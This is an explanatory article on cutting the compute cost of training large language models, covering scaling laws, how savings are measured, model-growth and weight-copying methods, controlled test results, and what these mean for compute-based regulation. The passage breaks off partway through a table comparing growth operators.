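# Cutting the cost of training large language models: model growth, parameter sharing and the consequences for compute governance

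## What does training a language model cost, and what counts as a saving?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. To train one, a developer sets the network's parameters to random numbers and then adjusts them repeatedly. For the largest models, this computation occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Two families of methods reduce the computation by changing the network itself. Growth methods train a small model first and expand it into a larger one. Parameter-sharing methods run the same layers several times instead of storing many different ones. These methods matter to regulators because some laws and proposals single out AI models by the amount of computation used to train them.

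### Layers, tokens and loss

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes that list through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's numbers separately. The adjustable numbers in the layers are the model's parameters, or weights.

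Pretraining is the long first phase of training. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An optimizer, the rule that updates the weights, then adjusts them to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss measures how poor the predictions are, as the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Validation loss is the same quantity on text the developer kept out of training.

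Researchers compare training methods on validation loss largely because it falls so predictably with scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss follows power laws as parameters, data and computation grow, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. These relationships are called scaling laws. In their fit, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%.

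### Six operations per parameter per token

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The usual estimate is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from two passes through the network. On the forward pass, each weight multiplies one number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2 operations per parameter per token. The backward pass works out how to change the weights. It needs one calculation for the weights and another to carry the error signal down to the layer below, each about as large as the forward pass, so it adds 4.

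For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens of text, the estimate is 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 1.26 × 10²² FLOP. An Nvidia A100 chip at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). One such chip would need about 66 weeks at that speed, and longer in practice, because no real run keeps a chip at its rated speed.

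The formula leaves out a term for attention, which grows with the length of the passage the model processes at once. The term hardly matters for the 1,024-token passages that Kaplan and colleagues used. By their full formula, though, attention over a passage of 100,000 tokens would roughly double the forward-pass computation of a model that represents each token with 8,192 numbers. At ordinary lengths the estimate is accurate. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted every operation for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

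It also assumes that each parameter acts once on each token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its feed-forward blocks, so N must count only the parameters that each token uses. If a model runs the same layers several times, N must count their parameters each time they run.

### How large a model, and how much text?

A fixed C leaves a choice open, since a developer can spend it on a big model and little text or on a small model and a lot. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to find it and fitted the formula

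L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The second is the penalty for having too few parameters (N), and the third is the penalty for too little training text (D). They concluded that N and D should grow in equal proportion, which led to the usual reference value of about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

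*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the ratio stays nearly constant across budgets because the two exponents are close. The figure of 20 is uncertain. The formula above, taken literally, would give a 67-billion-parameter model about 60 tokens per parameter, while the other two estimates in the same paper give 22 to 25. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites other work in which better data lowered the optimal ratio.

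Most developers now train far past this point. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) checked 257 base models. Among dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the median number of training tokens per parameter was about 6,800 for models below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 for those between 10 and 100 billion. Developers train smaller models for longer because a deployed model runs a forward pass for every token it produces, and each pass takes less compute in a smaller model. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) describes this as spreading the extra training compute over the model's working life. Its example is Qwen2-0.5B, which was trained on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times its compute-optimal budget.

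The formula gives a rough estimate of this tradeoff. The same 1.26 × 10²² FLOP can train a model of 1 billion parameters, instead of 7 billion, on 2.1 trillion tokens. The predicted loss is then 2.19 instead of 2.12, and a compute-optimal run could have reached 2.19 with about 40% of the compute. These figures are only indicative, because the token count lies outside the range of the original experiments. But the smaller model costs a seventh as much to run, so a company with heavy traffic would readily accept the higher loss. A method that saves compute at 20 tokens per parameter therefore still has to be tested at 1,000.

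### FLOP, parameters, memory, time and money

Papers on efficient training use "cost" to mean at least five different things, and a method can reduce one of them without changing the others.

FLOP is the number of floating-point operations. Stored parameters are the model's distinct weights. Memory is the space a run takes up on the chips, which is much more than the weights fill. At two bytes each, 7 billion weights fill 14 gigabytes, but for each weight training also needs a gradient and usually two running averages that the optimizer maintains. It must also keep every layer's intermediate results until the backward pass has used them.

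Wall-clock time depends on how many chips work at once and how busy they stay. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports about 5,200 hours on an Nvidia H200 chip for each billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. At that rate, the 7-billion-parameter example takes roughly 10,900 chip-hours, which is 57 days on 8 chips or a week on 64, if the work divides perfectly. The FLOP count is the same in both cases, and the cost is roughly the same because renters pay by the chip-hour. A drop in the rental price lowers the cost without changing the FLOP count or the training time.

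Sharing weights among layers is the standard example of a misleading saving. As *The Framework Tax* (2023) points out, it reduces the parameter count but not the computation, because each token still passes through as many layers. A mixture-of-experts model does roughly the reverse, using few operations per token but keeping all the experts in memory. Chinchilla used the same training compute as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, so the saving came after training, in memory and in the computation needed to answer queries.

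A method that needs fewer FLOP can still take longer to run. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that FLOP counts exclude the time chips spend waiting for data from memory or from other chips. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) found pairs of models whose ranking reversed when the measure of efficiency changed, and warned that researchers may unintentionally report only the measure that favors their method.

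### Three ways to state one saving

Suppose a standard run needs 100 units of compute to reach some loss and a new method needs 65. Papers may report this as a 35% saving (1 − 65/100), a 54% speedup (100/65 − 1) or a compute multiplier of 1.54 (100/65), meaning the standard method needs 1.54 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Many papers also write the multiplier as "1.54× speedup", which is easy to misread as a 154% speedup. If κ is the multiplier, the saving is 1 − 1/κ and the speedup is κ − 1.

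| Compute needed (standard method = 100) | Saving | Speedup | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10% | 11% | 1.11 |
| 78 | 22% | 28% | 1.28 |
| 65 | 35% | 54% | 1.54 |
| 50 | 50% | 100% | 2.00 |
| 25 | 75% | 300% | 4.00 |

The measures nearly agree for small gains but diverge as the gains grow. The second row is a real result from *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models* (Shen, Walsh and colleagues, 2022), which reported savings of up to 22% for a growth method, equivalent to a speedup of up to 28%. Savings from different methods also can't be added together. If two independent methods each save 35%, their multipliers combine to 1.54 × 1.54, or about 2.4, which is a saving of 58%, not 70%.

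To estimate a multiplier, researchers train the standard method at several budgets, draw a curve through the resulting losses, and read off the budget at which the curve reaches the new method's loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes this procedure, using straight lines to connect the measured points. Because loss falls very slowly as compute increases, a tiny error in loss causes a large error in the multiplier. Anything that makes the standard method look slightly worse than it is therefore greatly inflates the estimated saving.

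### What a fair test needs

A comparison of two training methods should give both the same total compute, including any used to train a small model from which a larger one grows. The number of training steps is a poor measure when one method uses less compute per step. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) also objects to FLOP and to raw wall-clock time, the latter because it fluctuates even on a single machine. It proposes multiplying the number of steps by the time one step takes on an agreed reference machine.

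The standard method also needs proper tuning before a new one is compared with it. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) re-tested ten alternatives to the usual optimizer, AdamW, many with claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times. Tuning only AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied recipe made training up to 2 times faster for a model of 100 million parameters. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative had a speedup above 1.4 times, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) found a similar effect at a much smaller scale. A change to weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step) had a multiplier of 1.52 before tuning and 1.03 after it. The advantage that remained after tuning grew with model size in Xin's experiments, whereas it shrank in Wen and colleagues'.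 But Xin's largest model used only 15 million parameters per token, and the results for the larger sizes come from single runs, so the optimizer study deserves more weight.

The learning-rate schedule can also exaggerate a saving, in a less obvious way. The learning rate sets the size of each update to the weights, and developers lower it towards zero as a run ends. Much of the improvement comes in that last stretch; *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that loss drops much faster during the decay than in the rest of training. If the run that needed 100 units had a 100-unit schedule, its learning rate was still high at unit 65, and its loss was higher than it had to be. A standard run with a 65-unit schedule might have come close to the new method's loss, and most of the 35% saving would then disappear. Kaddour and colleagues found this flaw in several of the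 papers they re-examined. They recommend fixing the budget first and comparing the methods only after both schedules have finished within it.

This mistake has also distorted advice on model size. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending extra compute mostly on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues trace that advice partly to using the same learning-rate schedule length for all runs, which made short runs look worse than they were. In their tests, performance was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run.

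Even in a careful test, the measured saving depends on what the standard method is allowed to change. Latent feedback, the method in Huang and colleagues, passes each token's final-layer output into the next token's input. With model size and the supply of distinct text held fixed, it saved up to 48% of the compute. But each token takes 1.20 to 1.27 times as much compute to train on, and when that extra compute was used to make the ordinary transformer larger instead, the fitted scaling law gave the larger transformer the lower loss in every case. Latent feedback therefore doesn't save training compute when model size can vary, though it may still be worth using because the larger transformer takes more compute to run. The same check applies to any method that runs its layers more than once.

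### Compute as a handle for regulation

Compute governance means steering the development of AI through the computing power it requires, by monitoring that power, restricting access to it, or attaching legal duties to its use. Compute appeals to regulators because it is easier to measure than capability or risk. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate training compute before a run starts, and that outsiders such as the companies renting out the chips can verify it without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a rule that applies only above some amount of it falls mainly on developers with the money to comply. And few firms design and manufacture the most advanced AI chips or operate very large data centres, so an authority has few companies to watch. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, and that better training methods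 make it a worse one by reducing the compute needed for a given capability. They expect this change to be gradual.

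## How is a smaller trained model turned into a larger one?

Growth methods rely on the pattern that, for the same compute, a small model's loss falls faster at first but a larger model's loss later becomes lower. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted predicts that, with 10¹⁹ FLOP, a model with 200 million parameters reaches a loss of 2.99 and one with 800 million reaches 3.08, because the smaller model is trained on four times as much text. With 10²⁰ FLOP, the larger model is ahead, at 2.60 against 2.66. The two have equal losses at roughly 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

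In staged training, Shen and colleagues train a small model while its loss is falling quickly, enlarge it, and continue training. The small model is the base model, and the growth operator is the rule that turns its weights into starting weights for the larger one. The growth factor is the larger model's parameter count divided by the base model's. Growing too early gives up some of the fast progress the small model can make with little compute, while growing too late spends compute on a small model that has nearly stopped improving. They therefore grow the model when the fall in loss per unit of compute drops to a fixed threshold, which they measure on small models and reuse on larger ones.

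Many growth operators are function-preserving, so the larger model gives exactly the same outputs as the base model until training resumes. Operators differ mainly in where the new weights come from. *Stacking Your Transformers* (Du, Luo et al., 2024) sorts them into four families, according to whether the new weights are copies of old ones, blends of old ones under a learned rule, zeros, or random numbers. Each family can make a model deeper, by adding layers, or wider, by adding neurons within the layers.

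### Adding layers

In a transformer, the attention step and the feed-forward block each add their result to the list of numbers they received. If x is the list entering a layer and f(x) is the total the layer adds to it, the next layer receives x + f(x). This residual connection makes a stack of layers fairly tolerant of extra layers, since each one only adjusts a list that was already usable.

The table shows four ways to deepen a model with four layers. "I" marks a layer that initially does nothing.

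| Operator | Order of layers after growth | Function-preserving? |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 1 2 3 4 1 2 3 4 | No |
| Interleaving | 1 1 2 2 3 3 4 4 | No |
| Copying a middle block | 1 2 3 2 3 4 | No |
| Identity layers | 1 I 2 I 3 I 4 I | Yes |

Stacking puts a whole copy of the model on top of the original. *Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training* (Wang, Panda and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to an observation that the upper layers of a trained model function much like the lower ones. Stacking still changes the model's output. In a four-layer model, for example, the second copy of layer 1 receives the output of layer 4 instead of the numbers representing raw tokens that it learned to process. In their largest tests, Du and colleagues trained a base model with a quarter of the target model's layers on 10 billion tokens, then stacked four copies of it.

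Interleaving inserts each copy directly after its original, so every layer's input stays close to what it received in training. One justification, that the layers are steps along a smooth path and doubling them traces it more finely, would hold only if each step were half as long, but plain copying repeats every step at full length. A developer can also copy only a block of middle layers. The first and last layers then stay next to the token input and the final prediction, and the model can grow by a factor of less than two. Shen and colleagues mention earlier work that grew translation models from 12 layers to 18 by copying only some of them.

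An identity layer passes x on unchanged, which requires f(x) = 0. Shen and colleagues achieve this by setting the learned scale and bias in layer normalization to zero. Layer normalization brings the list to a standard size before each attention step and feed-forward block, then multiplies it by the scale and adds the bias. With both at zero, the attention step and the feed-forward block receive only zeros, and they return zeros if their own biases are also zero. The layer can still learn as long as its weight matrices contain nonzero numbers, because the training signal passes back through them to the scale and bias. Once these change, the matrices start to learn too.

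Preserving the smaller model's output exactly doesn't seem to determine which growth operator works best. In Du and colleagues' tests, models grown by stacking trained slightly faster than models grown by adding layers that start at zero, even though stacking changes the output.

### Adding neurons

Net2Net, which Tianqi Chen and two colleagues introduced in 2015 for image-recognition networks, widens a layer by copying neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The next layer multiplies the result by an outgoing weight.

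A small example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The inputs are 1 and 2. Neuron A has incoming weights 1 and 1, so its sum is 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. Neuron B has incoming weights 2 and −0.5, so its sum is 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. The nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the neurons produce 3 and 1. With outgoing weights of 4 and −2, the output is 4 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 10.

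Copying both neurons makes the hidden layer produce 3, 3, 1 and 1. With the original outgoing weights, the output would double to 20. Halving those weights gives 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 10, as before. This works for every input, because a copy always produces the same number as its original. Net2Net picks the neurons to copy at random and divides each one's outgoing weights by its number of copies, counting the original. If only A were copied, its outgoing weight of 4 would become two weights of 2, and B's would stay at −2.

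In a deeper network, a hidden layer's inputs and outputs are both duplicated, so its weight matrix grows in both dimensions. To double the width, a matrix W is replaced with a two-by-two block of copies of W/2. *μpscaling Small Models* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that making k copies of every neuron and dividing the weights by k leaves the output unchanged.

bert2BERT, a 2021 extension of Net2Net, adapts the method to transformers. Because every layer adds to the same list of numbers, all layers have to duplicate the same positions in it. Layer normalization divides the list by its typical size, which stays the same if every entry appears twice but generally changes if only some do. Attention compares tokens by multiplying two lists entry by entry and summing the products. If every entry in both lists appears twice, the sum doubles. The usual correction, dividing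 by the square root of the list's length, offsets only a factor of 1.41, so the operator must remove the remaining factor of 1.41. It can avoid the problem by adding attention heads (the units that make these comparisons in parallel) without changing the size of each head.

HyperCloning, from Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Smart*, applies width copying to the kind of transformer that current language models use. The larger model holds n copies of every hidden number in the base model. For n = 2, Samragh and colleagues compared four function-preserving ways to fill the enlarged matrix, where η₁ and η₂ stand for blocks of random noise:

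| Variant | Upper half of the new matrix | Lower half |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | W/2, W/2 | W/2, W/2 |
| Diagonal | W, 0 | 0, W |
| Noisy symmetric | W/2 + η₁, W/2 − η₁ | W/2 + η₂, W/2 − η₂ |
| Noisy diagonal | W + η₁, −η₁ | η₂, W − η₂ |

The noise cancels because both halves of the input are identical and η₁ is added on one side and subtracted on the other. Shen and colleagues use the diagonal variant, which is equivalent to running two copies of the base model side by side and halving the final layer. In Samragh and colleagues' comparison, the diagonal variant gave the smallest improvement over random starting weights, and the two symmetric variants gave the largest.

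A function-preserving start does not guarantee that the larger model will keep the smaller one's accuracy once training begins. One of the HyperCloning models, grown from the 1-billion-parameter OLMo, lost accuracy early in training, then recovered and overtook the model trained from random weights.

### Learning the growth rule

Wang and colleagues replace the fixed copying rule with one that they learn from data. Their method, LiGO (short for Linear Growth Operator), writes all the base model's weights as one long list and multiplies it by a matrix:

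θ_large = M θ_base

Each entry of M sets how much one old weight contributes to one new weight. A short training run adjusts M so that the resulting large model has a low loss. The developer then discards M and trains the large model as usual.

Without restrictions, M would be far too big. Suppose the base model has 6 layers of width 512, the target has 12 layers of width 768, and each layer has a single square weight matrix. The base then has about 1.6 million weights and the target 7.1 million, so M has about 11 trillion entries.

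LiGO makes M affordable by splitting it into a widening step and a deepening step, and by giving each a Kronecker structure. The Kronecker product A ⊗ B is a large matrix made by replacing each entry of A with that entry times the whole of B. Multiplying a layer's list of weights by A ⊗ B gives the same result as the much cheaper product

W_new = B W Aᵀ

so a program never has to build the large matrix. B makes each new row of W a blend of old rows, and A does the same for columns. A row holds one neuron's incoming weights, which means that LiGO builds new neurons by mixing old ones. In the example, A and B each have 768 × 512 entries, or about 4.7 million in total over the six layers. The deepening step makes each of the 12 new layers a weighted blend of the 6 widened ones, which takes only 72 more numbers.

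LiGO is restricted to mixing whole neurons and whole layers, so it can't treat each weight separately. It still covers the older operators as special cases. In stacking, for example, each new layer gives a coefficient of 1 to the layer it copies and 0 to the others. Wang and colleagues train M for about 100 steps, which takes negligible compute compared with pretraining. They train it to reach a low loss rather than to preserve the smaller model's output, so LiGO isn't function-preserving in general.

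### Upcycling into experts

Upcycling turns a trained dense model into a mixture-of-experts model by copying a feed-forward block several times and treating each copy as an expert. This adds parameters without adding layers or widening them. Attention weights and the other parts carry over unchanged. The only new component is the router, a small matrix that scores the experts for each token and picks the best few. The router starts with random weights because the dense model has no router to copy.

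In a common design, attention has 4d² weights per layer and the feed-forward block has 8d², where d is the model's width. With eight experts, a layer stores 4d² + 64d² weights instead of 12d², about 5.7 times as many. If each token goes to two experts, it uses 4d² + 16d² weights, so compute per token rises by a factor of about 1.7. With one expert per token, compute hardly rises.

Whether upcycling preserves the function depends on how the model combines the experts' outputs. The router gives each chosen expert a share, and the layer multiplies each expert's output by its share and adds the results. Identical experts return identical outputs, so if the shares add up to 1, the result matches the original block's output. In some designs, though, the router divides the shares among all eight experts and then drops the shares of the experts it didn't choose. If the scores are nearly equal and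 the router chooses two experts, each keeps a share of about an eighth, so the layer's output starts at roughly a quarter of the original block's.

Random routing also makes the copies differ, because each expert processes different tokens and so receives different updates. While the experts are still identical, a token's prediction doesn't depend on which one processes it, so the router gets little training signal.

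### Why identical copies stay identical

Copied neurons in a widened dense layer have no router to separate them. Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. In the two-neuron example, suppose the loss rises by 1 for each unit of output. The gradient of an outgoing weight is then the number its neuron produces, which is 3 for both copies of A. The gradient of an incoming weight is the outgoing weight times the input, so both copies get 2 and 4. With a learning rate of 0.01, both outgoing weights fall from 2 to 1.97, and both pairs of incoming weights go from 1 and 1 to 0.98 and 0.96. The copies are still identical, so they get identical updates at the next step too.

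Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this the symmetry lock in *SPARKLING* and show that it holds for both AdamW and Muon, a newer optimizer that processes each matrix of updates as a whole. Ma and colleagues prove the stronger result that the wider model computes the same function as the base model at every step of training if the developer copies every neuron equally, adds no noise and rescales the learning rate and other settings to the new width. Doubling the width this way roughly quadruples the compute per token, but the model learns nothing that the base model wouldn't have learned.

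How often this happens in real runs is less clear. Samragh and colleagues found that duplicated weights became less similar in most layers as training went on. In their grown OLMo model, half of each sampled matrix's singular values (which indicate how many independent directions the matrix uses) started at zero. After training, the singular values looked much like those of a model trained from scratch. The researchers suggest that dropout, which randomly switches off some numbers at each step, separated the copies. Many current training recipes omit dropout, so developers can't count on it to do this.

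Splitting the outgoing weight unevenly is a remedy that takes little computation. If A's outgoing weight of 4 becomes 3 and 1 instead of 2 and 2, the output is still 10, but the gradients on the incoming weights are now 3 and 6 for one copy and 1 and 2 for the other. AdamW weakens the effect because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, which cancels most of a constant threefold difference. Yu and colleagues' own method, which works through the optimizer, reached a lower final loss than several earlier methods of this kind.

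Adding noise is more direct. Ma and colleagues copy the neurons and then add noise to every weight, using less noise for wider models. They take the rate at which the noise shrinks with width from μP, a set of rules for adjusting starting weights and learning rates to a model's width so that settings tuned on a narrow model also work on a wide one. In all their experiments, the best noise level was above zero. The noise raised the loss above the base model's final value, but the loss fell sharply within a few steps.

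### Shrink, zero, perturb

Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, give up function preservation on purpose. Their rule, shrink-zero-perturb, is

θ_target = λ · G(θ_base) + ε

where G pads each of the base model's weight matrices with zeros up to the larger size, λ is a shrink factor of 0.4, and ε is random noise added to every weight. The noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√width, or about 0.03 for a model of width 1,024. The same formula applies to all the weights, so a developer doesn't need separate rules for attention, normalization and feed-forward blocks.

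Neurons added by zero-padding alone can't learn. Suppose a neuron C is added to the example with all its weights at zero. Its output is 0, so the gradient of its outgoing weight is 0. Its outgoing weight is also 0, so the gradients of its incoming weights are 0. Adding noise to the weights makes these gradients nonzero, so C can start learning. When Mallik and colleagues grew a 32-million-parameter model to 286 million, the final loss was 2.76 without noise, 2.50 with a noise standard deviation of only 0.0001, and 2.46 with the standard amount.

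Shrinking addresses a different problem, which is that the old neurons' large, well-trained weights dominate the layer's output while the new neurons add only faint noise. Multiplying the old weights by 0.4 gives the new neurons more influence, but it also weakens what the base model had learned. A factor close to 1 leaves the old neurons dominant, and one close to 0 erases them. Across three base models and several target sizes, values between 0.2 and 0.4 generally worked best.

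The output changes completely at the moment of growth, but the grown models returned to the base model's loss within a few steps. In language models of up to 610 million parameters, shrink-zero-perturb also beat Net2Net, though the comparison covers only one way of preserving the base model's function. Mallik and colleagues assume that a developer has only the base model's weights, which rules out remedies that use the optimizer's state.

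Yu and colleagues also found that how much the loss jumped at growth didn't predict the final loss. They argue that an operator needs to preserve the typical size of the numbers passing through each layer, and that preserving the exact output matters less. The right correction to the weights then depends on whether the new neurons are copies or random. When a layer's inputs are doubled by exact copying, the old and new contributions are equal and add up to twice the original, so the weights need to be halved. Independent random contributions partly cancel, so their sum is typically only 1.41 times as large and the weights need to be divided by 1.41. In their tests, skipping this correction often gave a smaller jump at growth but a higher final loss.

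### Optimizer state and learning rate

Training builds up optimizer state as well as weights, and growing the model makes that state out of date. In AdamW, the state includes two running averages for each weight, m for its recent gradients and v for their squares, and each update is proportional to m/√v. In the two-neuron example, A's incoming weights had gradients of 4 and 8 when its outgoing weight was 4. After the split, those gradients are 2 and 4, so m should be halved and v divided by four.

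Shen and colleagues apply this correction to the weights that need it when they widen a model. When they add identity layers, they keep the old layers' averages and start the new layers' averages at zero. Without the correction, m would reach its correct value within a few dozen steps at common settings, but v can take a thousand or more. Until then, the updates would be only about half their proper size. Erasing the whole state was worse and made training unstable in their experiments.

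The optimizer state can also break the symmetry between copies. Yu and colleagues tested this by doubling the inner width of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model halfway through a run of 200 billion tokens. Copying the state to the new neurons, or erasing it for all neurons, leaves each copy with the same state as its original, and both led to a higher loss than keeping the state for the original neurons and erasing it only for the new ones. Rescaling the averages as Shen and colleagues do brought no further gain, probably because later gradients soon correct the error.

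Yu and colleagues also give the new weights their own learning rate, which climbs over 250 steps to 1.3 times its value at the moment of growth and then declines to the same minimum as the other weights' rate. Exact copying had done worse than random or zero starting weights without these measures, but it reached the lowest final loss once they were added.

This result is hard to reconcile with staged training. Shen and colleagues carry the state over symmetrically, so by the arithmetic above, their two side-by-side copies should stay identical. Yet their widened model's loss fell as fast as that of a model trained from scratch. Dropout or some other source of randomness may have made the copies diverge.

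A grown model is already partly trained, so its training also has to start at a suitable point in the learning-rate schedule. Shen and colleagues find the step at which a large model trained from scratch reaches the same loss as the grown model, and start the grown model's schedule there. If the base model took 10,000 steps to reach that loss and the large model takes 6,000, the grown model starts at step 6,000 of the large model's schedule. The ratio of the two step counts, 0.6 in this case, depends on the growth operator and hardly at all on model size, so it can be measured on small models. When Shen and colleagues restarted the schedule from the beginning instead, training became unstable.

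One aim of model growth is for the grown model's loss to fall as fast per unit of compute as that of a model trained from scratch, compared at the same loss. A growth operator that achieves this is called training-dynamics-preserving. A developer can tell from an operator's construction whether it preserves the smaller model's function, but can check whether it preserves training dynamics only by training the grown model.

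None of this bookkeeping is possible when only the base model's weights are available. In that case, Mallik and colleagues start a new learning-rate schedule, in which the rate rises over the first 1% of the run, stays constant, and falls to zero over the last 20%. The best learning rate for a grown model may also differ from the best rate for a model trained from scratch. Ma and colleagues show that growth changes how a very wide network trains, so they tune the learning rate and noise level on a miniature version of the growth step. For a GPT-2 model grown from 160 to 320 numbers per attention head, they found the settings by growing a much narrower model from 16 to 32. A test that reuses the from-scratch learning rate may therefore underestimate how much a growth method can save.

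## How much compute has growing a model saved in controlled tests?

Researchers first measured the savings from growth on BERT, a Google transformer from 2018 that learns to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Using progressive stacking, Gong and colleagues (2019) trained a 3-layer model for 50,000 steps, stacked it into 6 layers for another 70,000, and stacked it again into 12 layers for the last 280,000. If compute per step is proportional to the number of layers, this takes 18% less compute than training all 12 layers for 400,000 steps. According to Shen and colleagues, Gong's team saved compute only when they switched to the larger model early enough.

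Wang and colleagues later re-ran progressive stacking on BERT-Base, which has 12 layers of width 768, and matched the model trained from scratch with 34.1% less compute. Their own learned growth rule, LiGO, saved 44.7% of the compute and 40.7% of the training time when it grew BERT-Base from BERT-Small, which has 6 layers of width 512. For GPT2-Medium, a next-token model with 345 million parameters, LiGO saved 22.5% of the compute, starting from a model with 117 million parameters.

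These LiGO figures include the 100 steps needed to learn the growth rule but not the compute used to train the small model, which the developer is assumed to have already. BERT-Small had trained for 220,000 steps. Judging by the layer sizes, each of those steps took between a fifth and a third as much compute as a BERT-Base step, so training BERT-Small used 12% to 17% of the compute of the full 400,000-step BERT-Base run. Including that compute lowers the saving from 44.7% to roughly 30%. Wang and colleagues also tried a BERT-Small trained for only 50,000 steps, which gave a saving of 35.2% before counting its training. That training took much less compute, so including it still leaves a saving of a little over 30%.

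Staged training saved less compute, and did so less consistently. Shen and colleagues grew GPT-2 models of two sizes and compared them at three points in training with models trained from scratch. The table shows their results for growth in depth, with tokens per parameter calculated from their batch size.

| Full-size model | Steps from scratch | Tokens per parameter | Saving, depth doubled once | Saving, depth doubled twice |
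|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 million | 5,000 | 3 | 37.0% | 30.0% |
| 768 million | 10,000 | 7 | 11.0% | 14.5% |
| 768 million | 14,000 | 10 | 6.1% | 10.4% |
| 117 million | 3,750 | 17 | 24.7% | 33.3% |
| 117 million | 7,000 | 31 | 20.4% | 21.4% |
| 117 million | 11,000 | 49 | 19.8% | 15.9% |

For the larger model, doubling the depth twice saved the equivalent of about 1,500 steps at every point. If growth saves a fixed number of steps like this, the percentage saved must shrink as the run gets longer, and the longest of these runs stopped at half the usual compute-optimal amount of text. For the smaller model, doubling the depth once saved the equivalent of about 930 steps at the first point and 2,180 at the last, so the number of steps saved kept growing. Two model sizes are too few to tell which pattern is typical.

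### A test with finished learning-rate schedules

Kaddour and colleagues challenged savings of this kind in 2023. They gave each training method a budget of 6, 12 or 24 hours on a reference machine. They lowered the learning rate according to the share of the budget used, so every run finished its schedule when its time ran out. They fault the 2019 stacking paper, among others, for judging the baseline while its learning rate was still high.

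They tested stacking on a BERT-like model with 120 million parameters and on T5-Base, a transformer that reads one text and writes another. The reference machines were an Nvidia RTX 3090 for BERT and an A100 for T5. GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language-understanding tasks, and SNI is a collection of tasks described by written instructions. Each score is the average of three runs.

| Model and benchmark | Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
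|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, GLUE | From scratch | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| | Stacking | 76.8 | 78.4 | 79.4 |
| BERT, SuperGLUE | From scratch | 57.8 | 58.5 | 58.6 |
| | Stacking | 58.6 | 57.9 | 58.7 |
| T5, SNI | From scratch | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| | Stacking | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |

On T5, the stacked model scored higher after 6 hours than the baseline did after 12, which is a saving of more than half. With 24 hours, the baseline was ahead. On GLUE, stacking led by 1.1 points after 24 hours, but the baseline's scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

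Of the methods Kaddour and colleagues tested, only stacking consistently reached a lower training loss than the baseline, though the gap had almost closed by 24 hours. Their conclusion that the gains vanish against a baseline with a fully decayed learning rate is slightly too strong for stacking. Their results fit the fixed head start in the larger of Shen and colleagues' models, where growth helps a short run a lot and a long run very little. But both models Kaddour and colleagues tested were small, neither was trained to predict the next token as developers' models now are, and a day on one chip is very little compute.

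### Depth against width at 1.1 billion parameters

*Stacking Your Transformers* answered the challenge in 2024 with much larger runs. The researchers trained base models with about 400 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, grew them to 1.1 billion parameters using eight operators, and trained each grown model on another 97.5 billion tokens. The baseline was a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens.

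The grown models trained on 2.5 billion fewer tokens than the baseline to offset the compute used to train the base model. With a growth factor of 4 (counting only the parameters in the layers), each token takes a quarter as much compute in the base model as in the large one, so training the base model on 10 billion tokens uses as much compute as training the large one on 2.5 billion. The grown models and the baseline therefore used the same total compute, about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would take one A100 roughly 30 days at its rated speed.

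| Source of the new weights | Speedup, growth in depth | Speedup, growth in width |
|---|---|---|
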